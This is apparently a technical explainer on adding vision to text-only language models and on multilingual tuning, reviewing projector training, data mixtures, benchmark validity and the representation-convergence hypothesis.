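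*InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from Shanghai AI Laboratory, including one built on gpt-oss-20b. The lab released it on 26 August 2025 (InternVL, 2025), three weeks after OpenAI published the text-only original. The lab updated every weight in the encoder, projector and language model, first on about 250 billion tokens of text and images and then on another 130 billion tokens of instruction examples, before a final stage of reinforcement learning. This version scored 72.6% on MMMU.

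For each token, gpt-oss-20b uses only about 4 billion of its 21 billion parameters. Training it on 380 billion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²¹ operations by the 6ND estimate. That is a ninth of what Meta used to pretrain the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but more than a thousand times what an A100 can do in seven hours.

| Source | Language model | Weights trained | MMMU | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
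| *gpt-oss-vl-exp* | gpt-oss-20b | 24.5 million | – | – |
| autotrust | gpt-oss-120b | about 68 million | 43.7% | – |
| *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)* | GLM-5.2 | about 94 million | 52.0% | – |
| Lee and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | 49.5 million | 71.4% | 56.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | all 21.2 billion | 72.6% | – |
| *Kimi K2.5* | Kimi K2 | all, about 1 trillion | 84.3% | 78.5% |

The last two columns are not comparable. MMMU-Pro leaves out questions that text-only models could answer and offers up to ten options, where MMMU usually offers four. GLM-5.2 scores about 15 points lower on MMMU-Pro than on MMMU, and Kimi K2.5 scores about 6 points lower, so there is no fixed conversion between the two tests. GLM-5.2's 56.8% on MMMU-Pro is a much better result than the 52.0% that another GLM-5.2 build scored on MMMU.

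Even scores on the same test can be misleading. That 52.0% is lower than the 63.6% that Lee and colleagues measured for GLM-5.2 without images. The images may have distracted the model, but the test conditions also differed. Lee and colleagues allowed maximum reasoning effort and very long answers, and used 805 of the 900 questions. Autotrust's 43.7% is also hard to interpret, because without a run on the same questions with the images removed, we can't tell how much of the score depends on the model seeing them.

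Accuracy scores also don't show how reliably a model produces a usable answer. Chou, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the gpt-oss-20b version of InternVL3.5 with one built on Qwen3, and had to remove repetition loops and malformed answers from the models' output before analysing the reasoning.

### Adding images late or mixing them in early

Kimi K2.5 is the strongest evidence that adding vision with little compute gives a model much less visual ability than it could have. The Kimi team started from a nearly finished checkpoint of Kimi K2, a text model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, and continued pretraining on about 15 trillion more, mixing text with images and video. The model uses 32 billion parameters per token, so this second run took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, some 300 times as many as the InternVL training. Only part of that compute went toward adding vision, because the mixture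 also contained new text and a larger share of program code.

Kimi K2.5 scored 78.9% on BLINK. The projector-only GLM-5.2 averaged about 44% on the same 14 tasks, even though its encoder comes from the same Kimi series. The testing conditions differed, but hardly enough to explain the gap. Baseten also never trained its projector on several images together, so part of the gap comes from the projector's training data rather than from the frozen language model.

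To find out when images should come in, the Kimi team ran a smaller experiment. Every run had the same total number of text and image tokens, and images made up a tenth of each total. In one run, they were spread evenly from the start. In the others, they arrived after half or four-fifths of the training, at a higher concentration. *Kimi K2.5* gives these scores:

| Images start after | Share of images from then on | Visual reasoning | Reading text in images | Text knowledge |
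|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of training | 10% | 43.8 | 65.7 | 45.5 |
| 50% | 20% | 40.7 | 64.1 | 43.9 |
| 80% | 50% | 39.0 | 61.5 | 43.1 |

Early, moderate mixing scored about 4 to 5 points higher on the visual tests, and it helped with text knowledge too. The late run still learned most of what the early one did. Timing and concentration changed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. It also didn't test a frozen language model. Kimi K2.5 itself did not follow the better schedule from the beginning, since its training added images only after a nearly complete round of text pretraining.

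The Kimi team values joint training because of its next result. The team wanted to teach the model to use tools on images, for instance to crop them or count objects. Developers usually do this with worked examples that contain images, but the team used only text examples that expressed any operation on an image as Python code. The tuned model then applied such code to real images, for example estimating an object's size by reducing a picture to black and white pixels and counting them. In preliminary tests, adding image examples at this stage gave much worse results, possibly because good ones are scarce.

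The team thinks text-only tuning worked because joint pretraining had already connected images with text, so habits learned in text carried over. On this view, the text examples elicited a visual ability that pretraining had taught. But the tuned model sometimes ignored its images until reinforcement learning on visual tasks corrected this.

Joint pretraining can't be strictly necessary for habits learned from text to carry over to images, though. Lee and colleagues trained projectors for frozen Qwen3 models on examples without any reasoning. When they switched on Qwen3's reasoning mode, the 14-billion-parameter model reasoned in 81% of its answers on MMMU-Pro and the 4-billion-parameter model in 19%. Joint pretraining probably makes this transfer broader and more dependable, but testing this directly would require giving the same text-only tuning to a model that was trained on images only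 late.

In *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?* (ICLR 2025), Keh, Mercat and colleagues compared 300 models to study when to add images during training. For the main experiments, they took checkpoints of a 1.4-billion-parameter model at different points in its pretraining on 4.3 trillion text tokens. They trained each checkpoint on another 28 billion tokens, a tenth of them from captioned images, and then tuned it on visual instructions. Starting from the checkpoint 80% of the way through pretraining worked best, beating a start from the finished model by an average of 2% on six visual tasks.

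This seems to contradict the Kimi result, in which starting at 0% was best, but the 0% model that Keh and colleagues tested had no text pretraining. It was trained on only the 28 billion mixed tokens, while the 80% model had already been trained on 3.4 trillion tokens of text. Their comparison shows that a model needs to learn language before a short period of image training helps much, but it leaves open whether early images are harmful in a full-length run. Developers lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, towards the end of pretraining. Keh and colleagues therefore had to raise it again before adding images to the finished model, and they suspect this caused some of the loss.

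Both studies favour mixing a moderate amount of image data with text before pretraining ends, which beats adding images later by a few points. That gain matters to a company competing for the best model, but much less to someone who just wants a text-only model to be able to handle images.

### What happens to the model's text ability

A language model that is frozen while vision is added handles text-only prompts exactly as before. Its behavior can still change on prompts with images, as it did when GLM-5.2 lost its reasoning after Baseten's first training stage.

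Once the language model's weights do change, the mix of training data matters. In *MLAN*, Tu, Ni and colleagues (2024) put a 3-billion-parameter Llama model through the standard caption stage, then tuned it on 186,000 examples. Accuracy on CosmosQA, a reading test, fell from 67.8% to 47.6% when 6% of the examples were text only, as in LLaVA-1.5, but only to 64.8% when 75% were. The model tuned on more text also did slightly better on the image tests, and its tuning used about half as many tokens because each image takes up hundreds of them.

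The damage varied by test. Even with the image-heavy mixture, the 3-billion-parameter model's average score over all eight text tests barely changed, because tuning helped it follow instructions on some tests while its scores fell on others. An average can therefore hide a serious loss. When Keh and colleagues repeated the visual instruction data, they found a more regular trade-off, with image scores rising and text scores falling over the first four passes.

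Large projects prevent most of the loss in text ability by continuing to train on text. Wang and colleagues used about one part text-only data for every 2.5 parts data with images in the first stage of training, and one for every 3.5 in the second. Reinforcement learning on visual tasks even raised some of Kimi K2.5's text scores. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 84.7% to 86.4%. The Kimi team suggests that practice at extracting information from images helped with similar text questions.

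Changing the language model may be unnecessary for some purposes. Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff (2026), in *Projector Is All You Train*, added 3D input in the form of point clouds, which are sets of coloured points on an object's surface. They trained each model for 16 hours on a single A100, updating either the projector alone or the projector and LoRA matrices in the language model. The projector-only models were usually at least as good at naming objects, partly because they processed twice as many examples in that time. The LoRA versions lost some of their existing abilities. With only the projector trained, Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had trained on text, named 62% of the objects in a standard test when asked what they were, compared with 55% for PointLLM-7B, an older system whose developers had also trained the language model.

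Naming single objects is fairly simple, so doing well at it doesn't contradict the poor BLINK results. A frozen language model seems to be enough for recognising things and reasoning about them, but much less adequate for precise comparisons.

### Costs that the projector's price leaves out

The visible part of the cost could fall further. Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, studied LLaVA's two-stage recipe and found that 10 to 20% of the 558,000 captioned images already gave most of the benefit of the first stage. They then replaced that stage with a calculation that needs no captions and no training. It measures how the image vectors vary, does the same for the language model's word embeddings, and builds the projector's first matrix from the two:

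$$W_1 = V_t\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_s}\right)V_s^{\top}$$

The columns of $V_s$ are the 512 directions in which the image vectors vary most, and $\sigma_s$ is the amount of variation along each. $V_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the corresponding directions and amounts for the word embeddings. The matrix gives the image vectors the same overall spread as the word embeddings, without using any information about which picture goes with which word.

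After the usual second stage, models that started this way beat the standard recipe in three of seven combinations of encoder and language model, and averaged 98% of its score in the other four. They were weakest at reading text in images. The second stage also trains the language model, so it can learn the missing connections between pictures and words. This shortcut therefore wouldn't be enough for a project like Baseten's, where the projector has to learn all of those connections.

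Training the encoder is the largest hidden use of compute. *Kimi K2.5* reports that the Kimi team trained its encoder on about a trillion tokens, using a small language model called Moonlight to turn the encoder's output into captions. Moonlight uses about 3 billion parameters per token. If its weights stayed frozen, running the tokens through it and passing the error signal back took roughly 4 × 3 billion × 1 trillion, or 1.2 × 10²² operations. Baseten's first stage passed 66,000 images twice through GLM-5.2, which uses 40 billion parameters per token. At about a thousand vectors per image, that comes to 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, several hundred times fewer than for Kimi's encoder training.

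Even this leaves out Google's original training of SigLIP and the 15-trillion-token joint run, during which the Kimi team kept updating the encoder. Baseten took its encoder from Kimi K2.6, a later model in the series, so its cheap method of adding vision probably depends on the kind of expensive joint training it seems to avoid.

Much of the training data comes from other models. In the training that Lee and colleagues describe, Kimi-K3, which already accepts images, wrote the questions and answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna produced the reference answers for the reinforcement learning and judged whether responses matched them. To save training time, the researchers also started from Kimi's projector, adjusted to fit the new language model's embeddings. A developer without access to such models would have to pay people to write the examples, or use worse ones.

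Experiments add to the cost. Lee and colleagues estimate that the work in their paper took about 5,900 GPU-hours, not counting preliminary and failed runs. At $3 per GPU-hour, about what the weekend developer paid, that is nearly $18,000. That total covers projectors for seven language models and many side experiments, so a single successful run costs far less. Running the finished model is also expensive, since the GLM-5.2 version that Baseten recommends takes up 757 gigabytes and needs eight high-end data-centre GPUs.

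Copying the method avoids most of the development cost because the encoder, the language model and the recipe are all public. *fable glm vision* has already reused them to train a 44.8-million-parameter projector that lets GLM-5.2 find where to click in a screenshot.

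## What a model learns about the visual world from text alone

Baseten's projector is too small to store much knowledge, so when GLM-5.2 explains a chart, it relies mostly on the encoder and on its earlier training on text. To find out which texts mattered, researchers have to train many language models on different texts and then give them all the same visual training, because attaching an encoder to a finished language model can't show this.

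*Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies what language models learn about the visual world from text alone, drawing on more than 100 experiments at Meta that took 500,000 GPU-hours. The paper uses the term "visual prior" for what a model learns from text and later uses on images.

### Different text, same pictures

Han and colleagues trained language models of five sizes, from 340 million to 13 billion parameters, on text from 16 kinds of source, including code, mathematics, law, literature, writing about food and general web pages. Most experiments used a 3-billion-parameter model and 30 billion tokens. This is tiny by current standards, which made it practical to repeat the training with dozens of mixtures of these sources.

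Each language model then went through LLaVA's two stages of visual training, first on a million captioned images and then on 3.5 million instruction examples, 2 million of them with images. Because this training was the same for every model, any difference in visual scores between two models of equal size must come from the text they were trained on or from chance.

The researchers tested the resulting models on 16 public benchmarks in four groups. The "general" group contains ordinary questions about photographs, and the "knowledge" group contains science and mathematics problems with images. The third group requires reading text and charts. The fourth, "vision-centric", covers counting, depth, spatial relations and visual puzzles.

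Larger models and more training text both raised the average score. For reading text and charts, model size mattered much more than the amount of training text. On the vision-centric tests, small models soon stopped improving with more training text, while the largest kept improving.

### Code helps more than descriptions of scenes

In one set of runs, each model trained on a single kind of text. The models that did best on the vision-centric tests, all scoring above 42%, had trained on sources such as code, mathematics, academic papers, the arts or food. Text about the arts and food contains a lot of visual description, but code contains hardly any.

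To separate the two influences, Han and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter language model label 300 billion tokens of text in short segments. The labels marked reasoning about code, mathematics or science, and descriptions of the visual world, such as the names of objects, colours and shapes, or the relative positions of things. They then varied the share of each type from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points.

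Visual scores kept rising until reasoning text made up about 75% of the mixture. A small amount of visually descriptive text was essential, but adding more helped little. An ordinary web corpus probably already contains enough, because the labelling model found visual description in 27% of the web segments.

In a finer search, the best mixture was about 60% reasoning and 15% visual description, with an average visual score of 32.7%. The worst mixture scored 30.7%. All the runs used the same random seed, so it's unknown how much scores vary by chance, and gaps of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence of a real difference.

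The researchers also looked for a mixture that worked well for both language and vision. Their best mixture for language contained 33% reasoning text and 22% visual description. Raising reasoning text to 52% and cutting visual description to 15% lowered language accuracy only from 53.0% to 52.7%. The average score on questions about pictures rose slightly, from 32.4% to 33.3%, despite the smaller share of visual description.

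### Perception and reasoning

Han and colleagues conclude that the visual prior has at least two parts. A reasoning prior comes from code, mathematics and science, and carries over to images. A perception prior, which helps the model recognise what is in a picture, comes from broad and varied text and depends more on the encoder and the visual training.

Part of the evidence comes from comparing 105 of the 3-billion-parameter models. Models that did well on general questions tended to do well at reading text and charts (a correlation of 0.37), and models that did well on knowledge tests tended to do well on vision-centric ones (0.33). Correlations between tests from different pairs were close to zero or slightly negative. This pattern is consistent with two separate abilities, but noisy tests would also produce correlations this low.

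A check with three encoders is more convincing. The standard encoder in these experiments, MetaCLIP, learned from images paired with text, so it could have supplied some of the knowledge that seemed to come from the language model. Han and colleagues repeated the reasoning-text experiment with DINOv2 and MAE, which learned from images alone. As the share of reasoning text increased, scores on the reasoning-heavy tests rose in nearly the same way with all three encoders. The pattern of scores on the perception tests differed between encoders.

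They also removed parts of the visual instruction data. They used a model to sort 5 million examples with images into perception (1.8 million), reasoning (0.6 million) and others (2.6 million). Removing the perception examples lowered scores most on general questions and on reading text and charts. Removing the reasoning examples did much less harm, which suggests that the model had already learned reasoning from text. But the comparison is uneven, because they removed three times as many perception examples as reasoning examples. The "others" category also included ordinary questions about images, so every model was still trained on both skills.

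To test perception more directly, Han and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,861 images with multiple-choice questions about which object or scene is present. The model trained on web pages did best, and its lead was clearest on objects that filled less than 60% of the picture. They suggest that web text mentions many of the small things that more specialised sources leave out.

Han and colleagues' most direct test of whether reasoning carries over gave a less impressive result. They asked the models to explain their answers to visual questions and had another language model judge the explanations. As the share of code went from 0% to 100%, the average explanation grew from about 8 words to 53, and the proportion judged logically sound more than doubled, but only from 4.5% to 9.5%. They accept that some of the extra length may be a stylistic habit picked up from code.

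### A trillion tokens of text and about 1% for vision

To see whether the pattern held at a larger scale, Han and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. One used the best mixture for language, and the other the balanced mixture with more code and mathematics. Each run took 128 A100 GPUs about 32 days. Both models then received the same visual training on 2.5 million captioned images and 7 million instruction examples.

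| Text mixture | General | Knowledge | Text and charts | Vision-centric | All 16 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for language | 46.92% | 28.35% | 21.49% | 46.31% | 37.32% |
| Balanced | 49.59% | 29.02% | 23.63% | 46.59% | 38.64% |

The balanced model scored higher in every group of tests, but the sizes of the gains don't match the theory. Extra reasoning text should have helped most on the knowledge and vision-centric tests, but those scores rose by only 0.7 and 0.3 points, while scores in the groups that Han and colleagues associate with perception rose by more than 2 points. The balanced model also did slightly better on the text tests (65.5% against 64.7%), so it may simply have been a better model overall. The large runs support the claim that the choice of text affects later visual ability, but they give little support to the claim that reasoning text specifically improves visual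 reasoning.

The visual training was short compared with pretraining. If 5 million of the 7 million instruction examples had an image, there were 7.5 million images in total, including the captioned ones. At 576 vectors per image, the standard number in these experiments, that makes 4.3 billion image vectors. If each caption had 100 tokens of text and each instruction example had 500, the text adds another 3.8 billion. The total is about 8 billion tokens, or 0.8% of the trillion used in pretraining. If the texts were twice as long, the share would be 1.2%.

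About 99% of the tokens these models trained on came before any images, which shows how little visual data a developer needs to add once a model has been trained on text. The estimate leaves out the encoder's own training, and it doesn't measure what share of the models' visual ability came from text.

### Answering without looking

The low absolute scores are a problem for the whole study. According to Lee and colleagues' figures, random guessing gets about 26% on MMMU, one of the knowledge tests, and around 40% on BLINK, one of the vision-centric tests. The average scores were 29% on the knowledge tests and 47% on the vision-centric tests, so vision can't account for much of either. A model that learned from more code might just be better at inferring the likely answer from the wording of the question.

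Many of these questions don't require the image. *MMGist* (2026) reports that models given only the text correctly answered 51.2% of MMMU and 66.7% of AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams that is also in the knowledge group. Three of the five vision-centric tests come from CV-Bench, whose questions have patterns in their wording that a model can use to guess the answers. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model gained 13 points on CV-Bench by learning these patterns, without seeing a picture.

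Han and colleagues ran into the same effect in their own models. Before the normal instruction tuning, they added a round that used the same kind of questions and answers but withheld the images. This "blind" tuning can teach a model the format of the questions and how to guess, but nothing about what any picture looks like. The table compares its effect with that of the better text mixture, in percentage points:

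| Change | General | Knowledge | Text and charts | Vision-centric | All 16 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced text in place of the language mixture | +2.67 | +0.67 | +2.14 | +0.28 | +1.32 |
| Blind tuning, language mixture | +1.24 | +1.95 | −0.72 | +0.70 | +0.88 |
| Blind tuning, balanced mixture | +1.31 | +2.23 | −1.03 | +0.73 | +0.92 |

Tuning without images therefore produced about two-thirds of the gain that Han and colleagues got from changing a trillion tokens of text, which weakens any argument that relies on the overall average. But blind tuning helped most with knowledge questions and made the models worse at reading text and charts, where it is hard to guess the answer from the question. The balanced mixture improved performance on text and charts by 2 points, and better guessing doesn't explain that part of its advantage.

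Han and colleagues advise against using blind tuning in practice because it rewards a model for describing images that aren't there. Models often do this anyway. When the researchers asked well-known commercial models which of four things was visible in a picture, but attached no picture, several chose an answer.

How well a model can score without the images depends heavily on the test. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) describes a benchmark on which removing the image lowered six open models' scores by 34 to 61 points, so its questions clearly required the images. Running such a benchmark with and without images on models trained on each of Han and colleagues' text mixtures would answer the objection much better than the existing averages do.

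### Recognising things without training pictures

Another way to avoid the problem is to ask the same question about every picture, so that its wording doesn't hint at the answer. *Better Language Models Exhibit Higher Visual Alignment* (Ruthardt, Burghouts and colleagues, 2024) used image classification, where a model has to pick the right name for what is in a photograph.

They connected a frozen language model to a frozen DINOv2 encoder, which was trained without any text, by training one small projection. The projection runs in the opposite direction from LLaVA's, turning the language model's vector for a class name or description into a vector in the encoder's space. To classify a photograph, the software chooses the class whose projected vector is closest in direction to the photograph's vector.

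In the main experiment, the projection was tested on classes that were not in its training data. A projection trained on horses and tigers but not zebras, for example, can put "zebra" in the right place only if the language model already relates zebras to horses and stripes in a way that fits how they look. Accuracy was 4.5%, close to random guessing, when arbitrary codes replaced the language model's vectors. With vectors from Gemma-2 9B, it was 42.8% from the class names alone and 45.0% with descriptions of each class written by another language model. Vectors from BERT-Large, an older and much smaller model, gave only 14.2% from the names.

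This is the cleanest evidence that text teaches a model something about appearance, because neither the encoder nor the question could have supplied the missing connection. It is also evidence about perception, which Han and colleagues found harder to trace to any particular kind of text.

Language models that scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning in text, also tended to have higher visual accuracy, with a correlation of 0.77 across the models that Ruthardt and colleagues compared. Every model was trained on the same pictures, so the correlation shows that stronger models get more out of the same training. *When Language Models Start to See*, a summary on Burghouts's website, concludes that stronger models need far less image-text training. Models that get more out of the same data usually do need less of it, but Ruthardt and colleagues would have to vary the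 number of images for each model to measure how much less data a stronger one needs.

ShareLock is a general-purpose classifier built in the same way. Training it on 563,000 captioned images took less than one GPU-hour, and it correctly classified 51% of the photographs in ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. The classes were not strictly separated in this test, so the result is weaker evidence than the first of what came from text. It does show how little compute the last training step can take when both frozen models are good.

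### The convergence hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) offers a reason why vectors learned from text should fit images. It proposes that as neural networks improve, they converge on the same internal representation of the world, whether they learn from images or from words, because both come from the same underlying objects. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only the shadows of objects on a cave wall, much as a model learns from photographs or sentences and not from the objects themselves.

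Their mathematical argument begins with an idealised world in which every event produces exactly one image and exactly one sentence. Two images then occur close together exactly as often as the two matching sentences do. Certain networks learn by telling observations that occur together from observations that don't, and training pushes their vectors $f$ towards

$$f(a)\cdot f(b) = \log\frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)} + c$$

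Here $P(a)$ is how common observation $a$ is overall, $P(a \mid b)$ is how common it is near $b$, and $c$ is a constant. The left side is large when two vectors are similar, so observations that occur together more often than chance get similar vectors. These probabilities are the same for images as for sentences, so a network trained only on text will arrive at the same pattern of similarities as one trained only on images.

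Huh and colleagues estimated how similar colours are from how often they appear together in images, and separately from how colour words appear together in text. Both estimates roughly matched the similarities that people perceive.

Real images and text don't correspond this neatly. One photograph has many possible captions, and no photograph conveys a belief in free speech, as Huh and colleagues themselves point out. Language models also learn by predicting the next token, which isn't quite the kind of training the argument covers. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a version of the result for models that learn from matched observations of the same states of the world. It also finds that next-token prediction is a very inefficient way to achieve that result. An encoder with 109 million parameters, trained by the paper's preferred method,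 matched vision models more closely than language models 660 times its size did.

To measure agreement in real models, Huh and colleagues compared neighbours. Take a collection of photographs with captions, and suppose that one shows a beagle. In the vision model, the two closest photographs to it might be a wolf and a cat. In the language model, the two closest captions might be about a wolf and a dog lead. One neighbour out of two is the same, so the beagle scores 0.5. In general, with $k$ neighbours for each item,

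$$s_i = \frac{|A_i \cap B_i|}{k}$$

where $A_i$ is the set of neighbours of item $i$ in the vision model, $B_i$ is the set in the language model, and the top line counts the items in both. The final score is the average over the whole collection. It is 1 if the two models always agree.

Huh and colleagues compared language models' representations of 1,024 Wikipedia captions with vision models' representations of the matching images, measuring how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, which means that about 1.6 of the ten neighbours matched on average, compared with 0.1 for random choices. The researchers left open whether that is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with a lot left to explain.

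They also say that a text model can't process raw images straight away, and compare it to a person who is born blind and later gains sight. They think this person couldn't recognise shapes by eye at first, but after some visual experience could quickly connect them to shapes known by touch. A projector similarly connects images to what a language model has learned from text.

### What the critics found

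Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the measurement with far more images. In a collection of only 1,024, a photograph of a car may have the same neighbours in both models because the collection has few other vehicles. With millions of images, the vision model finds cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car. For one pair of models, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models, or pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections.

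When Koepke and colleagues kept the neighbourhood at 1% of the collection as the collection grew, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable. Both kinds of model group cars with cars, but they arrange the cars differently within the group. Longer captions helped little beyond 100 to 250 words.

Another criticism is that the measures can make larger networks look more alike for purely statistical reasons, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed. On some measures, vectors with more dimensions score higher even for unrelated data. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, and because researchers usually report the best pair, there are more chances for a high score. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their images, recorded how high the score could still get, and counted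 only agreement above that level.

After this correction, the correlation between language ability and a measure that compares the overall layout of the vectors fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which things are close together, but not on the distances between them. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of about a thousand is still a coarse comparison, so the remaining agreement is again on broad categories.

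Such corrections matter because some of the resemblance between networks evidently comes from building them in the same way. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared only language models and found that untrained networks scored 0.864 on a common similarity measure, while trained ones scored 0.612. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that shared neighbours are among the weakest kinds of agreement, whereas the original hypothesis claims one of the strongest.

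Later work also gives the hypothesis some support. Koepke and colleagues had found that recent language models no longer followed the upward trend on tests of knowledge and reasoning. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) traced part of this to poor captions. With careful descriptions written by people, agreement with vision still rose with language ability across 21 models, with a correlation of 0.66. Agreement scores passed 0.3, higher than for CLIP, whose image and text encoders were trained to match. Pairs of models of the same kind reached about 0.5.

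*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) intervenes in a model rather than only comparing vectors. It takes the direction that makes a text-only model more likely to produce a certain word, applies a rotation fitted on other words, and adds the result to some of the image patches inside a model that accepts pictures. That model's output then names a different object in that part of the image. This is good evidence that the two models use similar internal directions. But the second model contains its own language model, so some of the match may be between two language models rather than between text and vision.

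The evidence favours a modest version of the hypothesis, in which text and images lead to similar broad categories but different fine detail. That would fit GLM-5.2, which learned to name objects through a small projector but did poorly on most of BLINK's precise comparisons. Detail lost in the encoder could also explain that weakness.

This kind of agreement probably doesn't explain why code and mathematics help with visual questions. Herbst and colleagues found no significant link between a language model's agreement with vision and its score on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. A simpler explanation for Han and colleagues' result is that the model turns the picture into a form it can reason about, then reasons as it would with text.

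Adding vision to a text model with little training doesn't depend on convergence either, so it would still be possible even if the critics are completely right about the hypothesis. Koepke and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which networks behaved alike even though their internal vectors didn't match. A projector only has to learn a usable translation, which it can do between two quite different arrangements of vectors.

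### When text gets in the way

Training on text can improve a visual model more than training on additional questions about images. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), models trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about images and 80 billion tokens of other material, such as plain text, did better on visual questions than models trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone. Both groups trained on the same number of tokens, so the benefit must come from the kind of data. Variety is a likely reason, because replacing the text with video or captioned images also helped.

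But text is only a partial substitute for images. The same paper compared a text-only model with one trained on 520 billion tokens of text and 520 billion of video, captioned images and other visual material. After both were tuned in the same way on visual questions, the second did better. Kimi K2.5's developers also found that mixing in images from the start worked better than adding them late.

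*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a follow-up to Han and colleagues' study with the same corresponding author, looks at what goes wrong when images are added late in training. In one experiment, each model trained on a trillion tokens in total, and images were introduced after between 0 and 800 billion tokens of text. The later the images were introduced, the worse the model did on most visual tests. But models that got images later also trained on far fewer of them, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity.

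In a second experiment, each model trained first on between 0 and 800 billion tokens of text, then on the same 200 billion tokens of text and images. The more text a model had started with, the weaker the signals in the layers that process images, and the less it attended to image patches while writing a caption. The paper calls this "vision laziness" and suggests that a model with strong language skills can lower its training error by relying on the words around an image, so training pushes it less to learn from the image itself. These models had only about 2 billion parameters, and their language weights kept changing while they learned from images, so it is hard to say how much of the effect carries over to something like GLM-5.2, where the language model's weights never change.

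## How a mostly English model is made to work in other languages

A developer has to add parts to a text-only model before it can take in images, but the model can already take in text in any language. How sensibly it answers depends on how much of that language it has learned.

Developers have two main ways to improve the answers. They can tune the model on a few thousand example conversations, some of them in other languages, or they can use continued pretraining, which means running next-token training again on a large body of text in the new language. Tuning takes far less compute, but it works well only when the model is already competent in the language.

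### Tuning on two or three languages

In the Llama 2 experiments, Kew and colleagues replaced 200 of the 3,200 English conversations with Spanish ones, then 200 more at a time with Russian, German, Chinese and French ones. Even the most varied set was 69% English. They tested the models on five tasks in up to 19 languages, most of which never appeared in the tuning data.

| Task | What the model has to produce | Effect of adding tuning languages |
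|---|---|---|
| Answering chatbot requests | a free reply in the user's language | large gain |
| Simplifying a sentence | a new sentence in the same language | large gain |
| Finding an answer in a passage | a few words from the passage | small gain |
| Commonsense questions | a letter from A to E | no consistent gain |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | nothing, because the software compares probabilities | no gain |

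On the chatbot requests, most of the improvement came with the first 200 Spanish conversations. Scores levelled off once the tuning data covered two or three languages, and adding the tested language usually made no significant difference. The gains were large only where the model had to write at length in the user's language. This suggests that tuning mainly taught Llama 2 to reply in the language of the request. Kew and colleagues similarly interpret the result as the model learning "a simple mapping between input and output language".

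Kew and colleagues repeated the tuning with machine translations of the English conversations that the foreign ones had replaced, and found no significant difference. This suggests that the foreign conversations didn't help by covering new subjects. The number of languages mattered more than the number of foreign examples. Scores rose when 400 foreign conversations were spread over more languages, while adding more Spanish conversations to a fixed set of languages helped less. Perhaps tuning on several languages makes it easier for a model to learn the general rule of replying in the user's language.

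Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, measured the problem of answering in the wrong language more directly. They tuned some models on 52,000 English instructions and others on a sample of the same size drawn from nine languages. They scored the answers twice, the second time giving zero to any answer in the wrong language. The English-tuned models' scores fell by far the most, which means that many of their answers were reasonable but in the wrong language. Training on the mixed sample took no more compute and produced much more reliable models.

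### The foreign text that was already there

This small amount of tuning was enough because Llama 2's pretraining data already included a great deal of non-English text. Kew and colleagues estimate that it had between 2.2 and 3.4 billion tokens each of German, French, Swedish, Chinese, Spanish, Russian and Italian. A middle group, from Portuguese down to Slovenian, had between 0.2 and 1.8 billion tokens per language. Tuning improved performance in both groups, but not in Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, which were too rare in the data for Meta to list.

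Tuning other base models on the same conversations gave different results. Llama 2 70B, ten times the size, often answered as well in the more common languages as in English, though it still needed tuning in at least two languages. Its answers in the three rarest languages improved but remained poor. Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, did about as well as the much larger Llama 2 in most languages and better in Greek and Hindi. Kew and colleagues suspect that its training data contained much more of both, but they could not check because Meta has not published how much of the data is in each language.

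Falcon 7B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, gave useful answers only in Chinese and the major European languages. About 96% of its main web corpus is English, and its developers' heavy filtering may have removed much of the stray non-English text that helped Llama 2.

Blevins and Zettlemoyer measured the non-English text in six corpora that developers had used as English training data, and found between 300,000 and 406 million non-English tokens in each. They also read 200 of the lines flagged as non-English from each corpus. Most were in another language, but about a quarter of those from a collection of stories were ordinary English, often short bits of dialogue. Some lines contained an English phrase with its translation, which could teach a model how the two languages correspond.

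They then tested how well "English" models could label the words of a sentence as nouns, verbs and so on in about 50 languages. For the larger version of RoBERTa, a model from 2019, accuracy in a language had a correlation of 0.67 with the amount of text in that language it was trained on, and a weaker one with the language's similarity to English. The correlation with the amount of text was much weaker for BERT and T5, partly because their tokenizers replaced many unfamiliar characters with a placeholder.

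A correlation can't prove that the stray text caused the ability. A better test would be to retrain the models on text that people had confirmed was entirely English, but Blevins and Zettlemoyer doubt that anyone could do this at the scale of a modern corpus.

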